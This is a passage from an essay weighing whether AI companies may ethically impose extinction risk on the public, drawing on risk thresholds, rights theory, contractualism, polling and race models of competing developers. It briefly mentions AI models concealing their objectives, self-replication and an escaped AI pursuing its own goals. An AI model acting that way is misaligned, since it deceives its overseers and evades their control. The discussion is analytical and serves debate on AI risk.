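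These waits seem too short. If a risk starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes one percentage point, and the earlier sum favoured waiting even if AI could prevent every death in the meantime. Under Bostrom's formula, however, the best choice is to launch at once. The results differ because Bostrom gives people an average of 40 more years by assuming that one in 40 of them dies every year, whatever their age. At that rate 205 million people would die next year, more than three times the real number, since most people who have decades left will not die soon. With the real death rate of about 0.76 percent, the same formula gives a wait of nearly five years instead of none, and the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years. Both figures are a little too long, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but with them the argument supports much less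 hurry.

Most of Bostrom's critics have objected to the values in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only people who are alive now. One commenter pointed out that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to risk humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. Others said that people want more than long and pleasant lives, and that many of them care whether their children flourish and whether the world goes on. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions asking them.

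Bostrom told commenters that he does not think this moral view is correct, but that it is worth working out because it may form part of a better one. He also argued that governments spend far more on people alive today than on distant generations. That is true, but people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still think it would be terrible if there were none.

Bostrom says in the paper that he is not advocating any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving development underground or becoming permanent, but does not estimate how likely they are. Still, one commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as an argument for speed. Within days, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in *Import AI 445* under a heading that ended "so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026).

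### The charge against utilitarians

Some critics object to this whole way of reasoning. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published an essay the day after Coxon resigned. Its summary begins, "Utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs", and adds that they might risk human extinction to create it (Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*). *Utilitarianism* is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, no matter who experiences it. If AIs can be happy, and there could one day be trillions of them, a utilitarian might think that creating them justifies the loss of 8 billion humans.

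A leader who thought this way would have a much weaker defence against the charge of recklessness. The hospital driver endangers pedestrians to save a human passenger, whereas this leader would be endangering everyone for the sake of beings who do not yet exist and would replace humanity.

One commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum post about the essay, argued that an AI that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, and would have no reason to fill the universe with happiness. So even someone who wanted happy AIs to inherit the world would first need to solve the alignment problem. Another pointed out that a utilitarian might want humans to stay in charge because AIs may feel nothing, or may suffer. A third objection was that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because it can lead to an unwelcome conclusion, but impartial concern for others would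 also have required slave owners to free their slaves.

The first reply is the strongest, because it shows that this kind of utilitarian has little reason to hurry. But it would not reassure people who expect alignment to succeed and worry about what the builders would do next.

It is also hard to say how many leaders fit Hendrycks's description. Amodei and Altman publicly defend their work by citing its benefits to people. Utilitarian calculations also do not reliably favour taking risks. In Jones's models, caring more about future generations pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but above 90 percent if AI also halves the death rate. Bostrom reached his high figures by leaving future beings out of his calculations.

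### Limits for reactors, aircraft and drugs

Axios remarked that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Regulators have set numerical targets for some of these risks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for a nuclear plant to add no more than one-thousandth to its neighbours' risk of sudden death from accidents, or about one chance in two million a year. Its guideline for serious damage to a reactor's core is one chance in 10,000 a year. The Federal Aviation Administration requires that any fault likely to destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which it interprets as about one chance in a billion per hour of flight.

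Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, which averages about 1 percent a year. That is around 20,000 times the nuclear safety goal for people living near a plant. It is also roughly one chance in a million every hour, more than a thousand times the limit for an airliner, which carries only a few hundred people.

Comparing AI with reactors and aircraft is slightly unfair to AI. Engineers can use long experience with valves to calculate the risk that one will fail, while Hubinger's figure is a judgement. The risk limits for reactors and aircraft are low partly because there are other ways to generate electricity and because a passenger gains little from any one flight.

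Drugs are a better comparison, and Axios was too quick to include them. The Food and Drug Administration has no single limit on acceptable risk, because it weighs each drug's dangers against its benefits for the patients who will take it. It approved clozapine, with regular blood tests required, for people with severe schizophrenia whom other drugs had not helped, although about 1.3 percent of patients in early trials developed a potentially fatal blood disorder within a year. A vaccine against rotavirus left the American market in 1999 after it appeared to cause a bowel obstruction in one or two of every 10,000 infants. The infants were healthy, and most would have recovered from rotavirus without the vaccine.

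Bostrom would say that humanity resembles the patients more than the infants. That may be true of people with a terminal illness, but most people alive today are not about to die and could take the treatment later, when it is safer.

### The first atomic test

Scientists had to decide at least once before whether to risk destroying everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and that the energy released could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. The idea horrified Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance".

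In a 1959 interview published by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. This account is second-hand and dates from many years after the events. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, dismissed the idea that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

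The best-known calculation is in an August 1946 report by Teller and two colleagues, written a year after the first test, although the earlier reasoning was probably similar. They compared how fast burning nitrogen would produce energy with how fast the hot air would lose it as radiation. Where they did not know a quantity, they assumed the most dangerous plausible value. The losses were always greater than the gains, by a factor of about 1.6 in the worst case, which required temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could reach. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had too little experimental support. Teller had told a colleague in 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test, when they were extrapolating further from known facts.

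Häggström sees a similarity between that ending and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The report described the model as probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own. It also called for further research, but the people in charge went ahead, as they had in the earlier case.

The bomb makers had a calculation that could settle the matter. They were worried about a particular reaction involving nitrogen, and the laws governing it would be the same during the test as before it. Nobody can yet work out from established theory how a superintelligent AI would behave. Unlike nitrogen, an AI might also conceal what it will do, and Anthropic has warned investors that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives.

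If Buck's account is right, Compton also set a limit before he knew how large the risk was. His limit of three in a million was equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths, given the world's population in 1945, and a 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times as high. The number may have been arbitrary, but a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for people to decide that whatever risk they find is acceptable. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a real condition but doesn't include a number.

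The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2023 that a risk of extinction below 2 percent would not be a good enough reason for him to halt AI development, because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

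## Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

Adding up expected lives treats everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives an example where this seems unfair. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman knows how to stop it. If he goes in, he has a 90 percent chance of dying. If the factory releases the gas outdoors instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending him in would cause 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas would cause 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to put nearly all of the danger on one man.

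If the danger from AI is unfair even though it falls on everyone, the reason is that nearly all the people who face it had no say in the decision and cannot avoid the consequences. Even if AI leaders are right that the expected benefits of their work exceed the expected losses, they could still be wronging the people they endanger.

### How small a risk can violate a right

Most people think they have a right not to be killed. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of being killed could still violate that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the question is hard to answer because, if even the tiniest chance violates the right, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live.

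The view that people have rights only against harm, and none against risk, is no better. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed this problem in *Imposing Risks* (1986). If a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, and the chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out, nobody is harmed. But Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that a bystander could rightly have used force to stop the man, and that no amount of fun could have justified what he did, which are both signs that he violated the stranger's rights.

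Smith objects to the obvious compromise that people have a right only against risks above some threshold, such as one in 500,000. Suppose the man has 100,000 revolvers, one of which holds a single bullet. He picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at the stranger. With six chambers in each revolver, the chance of death is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but he still has no right to do it.

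A threshold also gives people a reason to spread a danger around. Someone with a toxic chemical could dump it in a pond, giving one neighbour a one-in-1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, giving each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those figures, only dumping it in the pond violates anyone's rights. Yet dumping it in the river has about a 63 percent chance of harming at least one person.

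The philosopher David McCarthy proposes dropping thresholds. He thinks every risk infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can make the infringement permissible, just as someone who suddenly falls ill may take a stranger's medicine to survive. Smith points out that making toast carries a minute risk of burning down the neighbour's house, and objects that the neighbour's rights are not worth much if wanting toast is a good enough reason to infringe them.

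These puzzles are mostly about tiny risks. A 10 percent chance of death is much closer to ordinary Russian roulette than to making toast, and any plausible threshold would forbid imposing it without a strong justification. It also combines the worst features of the pond and the river, because the risk to each person is large and 8 billion people face it. The puzzles matter more to a leader who thinks his own company adds only one chance in a million to the danger. On McCarthy's view, he still needs a reason he could give to everyone affected.

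But rights do not settle the matter against the companies. Even Nozick, who came close to treating rights as absolute, left open whether people may infringe them to avert "catastrophic moral horror". A company that believes it is preventing a worse catastrophe would say it is in that situation.

### What people lose if nothing goes wrong

If AI turns out well, it is not obvious what people lost by being put in danger. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that imposing a risk on people can take away some of their freedom. He compares it to laying a trap, which removes the option of walking safely across that ground even if nobody is caught. He accepts that some risks take away nothing that matters, since a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who never leaves the city.

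The risk that a superintelligent AI kills everyone leaves no one with a safe option. People can move away from a chemical factory or refuse to board an aircraft, but they cannot escape human extinction by moving to another country. If imposing a risk is wrong because it takes away people's safe options, imposing this one is about as wrong as imposing a risk can be.

But a reviewer for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, objected that talk of people losing options is metaphorical, because in some cases the victim has as many choices as before. A 20-year-old can still train as a doctor or start a family, though there may now be a 10 percent chance that AI cuts those plans short.

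Bowen (2022) raises a more serious problem in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*. A sleeping person is not choosing between options, and a baby cannot yet make the kind of choices Oberdiek has in mind. Yet playing Russian roulette on either of them is plainly wrong. AI endangers hundreds of millions of small children, and a theory that cannot explain what is wrong with endangering them leaves out something important.

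Bowen concludes that being at risk is rarely, if ever, a harm in itself, though he assumes that imposing the risk still matters morally. That seems right. The man with the revolver treats the sleeper's life as something he may gamble with, and this is wrong whether or not the sleeper loses anything. If AI leaders are doing the same, they are acting wrongly even if the outcome is good.

### A fair exchange of risks

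Hansson starts from each person's right not to be put at risk by others, and then asks when something else overrides it. He cannot require everyone's actual consent, because anyone could then veto everyone else's driving and heating. He also objects to relying on what people *would* agree to if they thought it over, as a defender of the AI companies might suggest, because people who think carefully still disagree about how much risk to accept. In Charles Jones's models, too, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how cautious a person is.

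He then builds up a rule in stages. Allowing any risk whose total benefits outweigh it would let a factory poison its neighbours for the sake of distant customers. Allowing only risks that benefit the person exposed would ban driving, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip. But people can exchange risks, as when I let you drive past my house in return for being allowed to drive past yours. They can also exchange different kinds of risk, as when I live near a factory that makes your medicine and you live near one that makes my paint.

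An exchange can still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which the lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the upper class is safe and does very well. His final rule, which he calls preliminary, therefore allows people to be put at risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Someone who endangers Ms Smith has to explain why it is acceptable for her in particular to face the risk, not just why the risk is acceptable in general.

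Suppose Ms Smith is a farmer in Malawi. Unlike two drivers, she and Sam Altman are not exchanging risks, because nothing she does could kill him and everyone he knows. She might get better medicine and cheaper advice in return for bearing the risk. If AI doubled her life expectancy, the exchange could well benefit her, provided she could afford the treatments. Even if she gained, she would face the same chance of extinction as the founders of a company that investors may value at $2 trillion, without owning any of it.

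A company could offer people some compensation for the risk it imposes on them, for example by giving away much of its profit or guaranteeing cheap access to new drugs. It would have to do so in advance, since nobody would be left to compensate after human extinction.

Hansson's theory is one of the easier main theories for an AI company to satisfy, because it does not require individual consent. The company must still show that people far from San Francisco gain enough to make the danger worthwhile for them and that they get a fair share of the benefits, which a promise that AI will benefit humanity as a whole does not show.

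### Justifying the risk to each person

*Contractualism*, a theory developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also requires a justification that each person could accept. An act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and the strongest individual objection decides whether it is rejected, however many people have weaker ones. Saving one person's life therefore takes priority over curing any number of headaches.

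The strength of an objection is harder to judge when nobody knows who will suffer. Scanlon earlier held that we should look at the outcome and ask who has the strongest complaint. The philosopher Johann Frick thinks we should instead look at each person's prospects before the outcome is known. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the difference with an example from Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

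| Vaccine | What it does | Strongest complaint before the outcome | Strongest complaint after the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death, for about 1,000 children |
| 3 | Leaves 999,000 children in full health but does nothing for 1,000 known children | Certain death | Death, for 1,000 children |

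Frick chooses vaccine 2. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0, then vaccine 1 is worth 8 to each child and vaccine 2 has an expected value of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. A doctor could tell every child, including those who later die, that vaccine 2 was the best choice for them at the time. On Scanlon's earlier view, the doctor should choose vaccine 1, because some children are practically certain to die under vaccine 2 and dying is much worse than losing the use of a leg. Scanlon later changed his mind and credited Frick's argument.

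Rüger thinks that on Frick's view, not knowing who would die makes too much difference. Suppose a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot one dead or disfigure the other 25, lowering each one's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see who would be shot, contractualists say that the 25 should suffer the smaller harm. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who would be shot. Each hostage's expected wellbeing is about 9.6 if the villain shoots one person and 9.5 if he disfigures 25, so Frick's view favours the killing.

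Another objection, made in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that Frick's approach cannot explain why society owes compensation to people harmed by a risky but useful practice. If the practice was justifiable to them beforehand, it is unclear what complaint they have once the harm occurs.

Contractualism gives a surprising result when applied to AI. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone at once, and otherwise brings better medicine. A dying man would live one more year without AI and 20 with the new medicine. A ten-year-old girl would live 70 more years without AI and 75 with the new medicine.

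| | Expected years without AI | Expected years with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying man | 1 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | +17 |
| Girl | 70 | 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 | −2.5 |

Unlike the vaccine, AI is not in everyone's interest, and nobody could honestly tell the girl that it was the best choice for her. But the man loses 17 expected years if nobody builds AI, while the girl loses only 2.5 if somebody does. On Frick's approach his complaint is stronger, and since complaints are not added together across people, it would still take priority if there were one dying man and a billion girls. A contractualist who dislikes this conclusion could say that a complaint about being killed counts for more than a complaint about not being rescued. That is plausible, but the objection to building AI would then depend mostly on the distinction between killing and failing to save.

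Scanlon's earlier view does not clearly help the girl either. Some child was practically certain to die in the vaccine case, whereas with AI the most likely outcome is that nobody dies, and otherwise everybody does. If the girl's possible loss of 70 years counts in full, her complaint outweighs the man's, but by that reasoning even a minute chance of her death could stop him from getting his medicine. If the loss is multiplied by its one-in-ten chance, her complaint is worth 7 years and his again outweighs it.

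Future people are an even harder case for any theory about what we owe to individuals. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born later never exist, so none of them can complain. Other catastrophes would leave victims, because people born into a permanent dictatorship or a world controlled by AI would live with the results of a risk that an earlier generation took. Nobody can ask for their consent now, which is a reason to be more careful about outcomes they could never reverse.

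### Leaders who would die too

AI leaders would die in an extinction along with everyone else, whereas a factory owner who lives upwind avoids his own pollution. This shared danger is some evidence that AI leaders do not hold other people's lives in contempt, and it gives them a reason to estimate the risk accurately.

People sometimes accept serious risks from their own work, so an AI leader's willingness to share a risk is not evidence that it is low. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, lists inventors who were harmed by their own work. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. He was entitled to risk his own life, but that would not have entitled him to test the engine in a crowded street.

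People also differ in what they would risk their lives for. Elon Musk said in 2025 that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it weren't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Someone who feels that way gains something from taking the risk that most people would not. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error methods that developers use to train AI, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs replaced us. People who are comfortable with that prospect cannot reassure others by pointing out that they would die too.

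The same companion notes that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a one-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. An engineer who built a bridge with a 10 percent chance of collapse could not justify the risk to other drivers by driving across it too.

### Whether using AI counts as agreeing to the risk

A student who asks a chatbot to check an essay has not agreed to let its maker build a superintelligence. A company might say that the millions of people who choose to use ChatGPT and Claude have accepted the risks, and they may have accepted some, such as a wrong answer or a leak of their data.

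Agreeing to a risk means little if refusing would leave a person just as exposed. People who go to a crowded bar during an epidemic arguably accept the risk of catching the disease, because they could have stayed at home. But someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription is in as much danger from a future superintelligence as before, and so is someone who has never used a computer.

The public's lack of protest might be better evidence of consent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named it as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two.

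This could mean they accept the risk, though it would be strange to think one's own children will probably die and not mind. They may feel they can do nothing about it, or they may not have taken it in. Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, favours something like the last explanation. She draws on Günther Anders, a philosopher who argued after Hiroshima that people had become able to produce far more destruction than they could imagine. We can picture one dead child, but extinction is an abstraction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about extinction mobilised them least, while those about jobs and children mobilised them most.

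If people cannot really imagine a danger, their silence is poor evidence that they have agreed to it. The poll also came before the summer's security incidents and Coxon's resignation.

### What voters want and what governments have allowed

Perhaps the public has consented to the risks of AI through its elected representatives, since AI companies operate openly in democracies that could have stopped them. Governments also build motorways and raise speed limits, which can endanger people, without most of those people personally agreeing. Anyone who dislikes such a decision can vote against the government at the next election.

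Polls suggest that the American government is not doing what its voters want. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation. Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and 67 percent disapproved of his handling of AI.

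The figures do not show that 64 percent object to the risk of extinction. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers as to keep AI under control, and a truck driver in the report was mainly afraid that self-driving trucks would take his job. A Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of 2,000 American adults asked more directly about danger. Two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if developers built it without proper safeguards. But the condition about safeguards makes the claim easy to agree with, and the institute campaigns on the issue.

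These polls mainly measure views on speed, priorities and expected harm, not the maximum risk the public would accept. Someone could want AI to slow down and still accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe for a cure for cancer. The polls therefore don't show that the public has rejected every possible gamble, but the companies cannot claim that it has accepted this one. They don't have everyone's consent, and even if a majority's consent were enough, most people think they are going too fast.

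Government permission is more convincing when officials have examined a danger and decided to allow it, as they do when they license a nuclear reactor. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio was still asking governments to introduce licences for frontier AI. Until they do, the companies can say that nobody has forbidden their work, which is a weaker claim than saying the public's representatives have approved the risk.

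Even a careful decision by Congress would give no say to most of the people in danger, because the United States has only about 4 percent of the world's population. A farmer in Malawi who thinks American companies are taking too great a risk with her life cannot vote out the politicians who let them.

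## Whether worse competitors excuse going ahead

AI companies can answer the farmer in Malawi that she would be in danger whoever built the technology. The *competitor defence* is the claim that building dangerous AI is acceptable because less careful rivals would otherwise build it. Some people who make this claim mean that AI is coming anyway, so it makes no difference who builds it. Others mean that a careful company lowers the total risk by taking part, or that a leading company can get its rivals to behave better.

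The claim that it makes no difference who builds AI conflicts with the claim that a careful company makes the world safer by building it.

### What the leaders have claimed

Elon Musk has come closest to saying that his own participation makes no difference to whether AI is built. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him as saying in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he could be a spectator or a participant, and preferred to be a participant. This explains why he wants to take part but gives nobody else a reason to want him to.

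In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". He added that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped.

OpenAI's first version of the defence was mainly about Google. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

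Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that they expected AI to be less dangerous with their company in the field than without it. Anthropic would develop and publish ways to shape how AI behaves and prevent misuse, so that other companies could adopt them, and it would argue for sensible regulation. He calls this the race to the top, and denies that it means trying to finish a safe system before someone else finishes a dangerous one.

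For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei also admits that while the race to the top works better for a leading company, which has more influence over the others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy overall.

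This admission rules out the simplest form of the defence, because a company that speeds up the whole field is making a difference. Its leaders therefore have to show that the good the company does outweighs the harm of the extra speed.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who has small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would otherwise go to a man with no such scruples who would pursue the research more keenly.

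A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams disagreed, because he thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around, and Williams thought that expecting him to drop it whenever somebody else's plans made that useful was an attack on George's integrity.

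One could reply that George is putting his clean conscience ahead of the people the weapons might kill. This reply is stronger when the stakes are higher. If joining an AI company halved the chance that everyone would die, refusing for the sake of one's integrity would seem self-indulgent. But the reply depends on George reducing the danger. If he and the other man would do exactly the same work, he can say only that the victims would be no better off if he refused. A hired killer could say the same if another killer was waiting to take the contract, and nobody would think it made the killing permissible.

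George's case is also more favourable to the defence than the AI companies' situation. He would reduce the danger by being slow and half-hearted, whereas Amodei says Anthropic has most influence when it is ahead. George would also keep the keener man out of the laboratory by filling an existing post. A founder creates a new laboratory without removing the keener man from the old one, and OpenAI kept operating after Anthropic opened.

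Another British philosopher, Jonathan Glover, examined this kind of reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one person's lunch, each has clearly harmed someone. If each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but every bandit can say that nobody would have noticed if he had stayed at home. Glover holds each bandit responsible for his share of the total harm, even though his share of any one person's loss is too small to notice.

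This is a good answer to an engineer or investor who says that one person among thousands cannot matter. It does not apply to someone whom a rival would fully replace, like a bandit whose beans another bandit would otherwise take. But replacement is rarely complete. Amodei wrote that others would build AI *nearly* as fast, and even a short delay could be valuable.

Suppose a company is no more careful than its rivals, and its departure would delay the dangerous system by only a month. If a year of extra safety work reduces the risk by one percentage point, a month reduces it by about 0.08 points, which would save 6.8 million lives in expectation. About 5.2 million people die in an average month, so the delay would save more lives than would be lost by waiting, even if AI could have prevented every one of those deaths. A company's departure could therefore matter a great deal even if its rivals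 would build the system nearly as soon, though this assumes that they would use the extra month for safety work, and they might not.

### When a careful company lowers the risk

The claim that a careful company makes AI safer is easier to test with numbers. Suppose only two companies could build a dangerous system, and the first to do so determines what happens. The careful company's system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and its rival's a 20 percent chance.

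If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20 percent. If it enters and gets there first half the time, the risk is the average of the two:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%

So far the defence succeeds, because the careful company's entry cuts the danger by a quarter, saving 410 million lives in expectation.

But competition may make both companies hurry. If each company's risk grows by 40 percent, the careful company's rises to 14 percent and its rival's to 28 percent. The average is then 21 percent, which is worse than the 20 percent risk if the careful company had never existed. An increase of a third would be enough to cancel the careful company's benefit, because it would raise the average from 15 percent to 20 percent.

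The table shows how much the careful company's entry could increase both companies' risks before it did more harm than good, if the rival's risk would otherwise be 20 percent. This break-even point depends on how much safer the careful company is and how often it comes first.

| Careful company's own risk | First a quarter of the time | First half the time | First three-quarters of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
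| 10% | 14% | 33% | 60% |
| 15% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| 18% | 3% | 5% | 8% |

If a company is only slightly more careful than its rival, even a small speedup in development can cancel the benefit of its extra care. A company that is twice as careful and usually wins can speed up development much more before that happens. This is the best argument for trying to lead, since a careful company that always comes second speeds up the race without ever replacing the dangerous system with a safer one.

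Nobody knows where Anthropic belongs in the table. In his September essay, Amodei described security incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, as similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe. That is some evidence of a difference, but a handful of incidents can't show whether one company is twice as safe as another. Anthropic's effect on how fast its rivals move is even harder to measure, because nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

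The calculation also favours going ahead by assuming that only the first system matters. If both companies end up building dangerous systems, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. Entry then raises the risk even if nobody hurries. Amodei answers that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, a safe system built first could protect people from the second one. But the case for going ahead then relies on a further forecast about a technology that does not yet exist.

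### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model

The 40 percent increase was an invented figure. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how much safety competing teams would give up.

In their model, each team has a fixed level of ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, because precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

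A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Each team's ability varies at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is small, teams differ little in ability, so cutting corners is a good way to win.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. However, there was already a 1-in-*n* chance that it would win, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster for nothing. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

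*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level equal to *μ*, the importance of capability relative to safety, divided by the number of teams times their enmity. If the result is more than 1, they take every precaution. If *μ* is 1, two teams with the maximum enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. A third such team raises it to 67 percent.

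Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas with *μ* set to 1.

| What teams know about ability | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

These results show what makes a race dangerous, but they are not forecasts. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, extra teams can help by making it more likely that a strong team wins without cutting corners. The race is safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

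When every team's ability is known, the leading team always wins and sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1 and the team leads by 0.6, the risk is 40 percent. If a new team then appears only 0.2 behind the leader, the risk doubles to 80 percent. A careful company that enters the race and comes a close second can therefore increase the risk.

The model assumes that every team cares equally about avoiding disaster, so it cannot show what happens when an unusually careful one joins, which is the case the competitor defence most depends on. Each team also chooses its safety level only once and cannot make agreements or react to what the others do.

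### How much influence a leader needs

A company that makes its rivals safer could do good even if it also makes them hurry. In the earlier example, entry increased both companies' risks by 40 percent and the total came to 21 percent. If the rival had first followed the careful company's example and cut its own risk from 20 percent to 18.6, the total would have been 20 percent, the same as if the careful company had stayed out. Any further improvement would have made entry worthwhile. With these numbers, then, the race to the top needs only a small effect on the rival to justify entry.

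There is some evidence that it works. Soon after Amodei announced Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, Altman promised to match it. According to Amodei, the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. His story about recruits is also plausible, although he has an interest in telling it.

A company may also lower its own standards because its competitors' are lower, in which case it is no longer raising theirs. Quartz, citing a Bloomberg report, reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had retreated from an earlier pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. Anthropic attributed the change to a regulatory climate that had come to put national competitiveness ahead of precaution.

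The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing other companies into both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad bargain because even the best practices in the industry are "woefully inadequate". If those practices reduce a 20 percent risk only to 18 percent, spreading them will not make up for much extra speed. Mowshowitz also says Amodei admits to racing to superintelligence, which goes further than what Amodei wrote, but the criticism does not depend on that claim.

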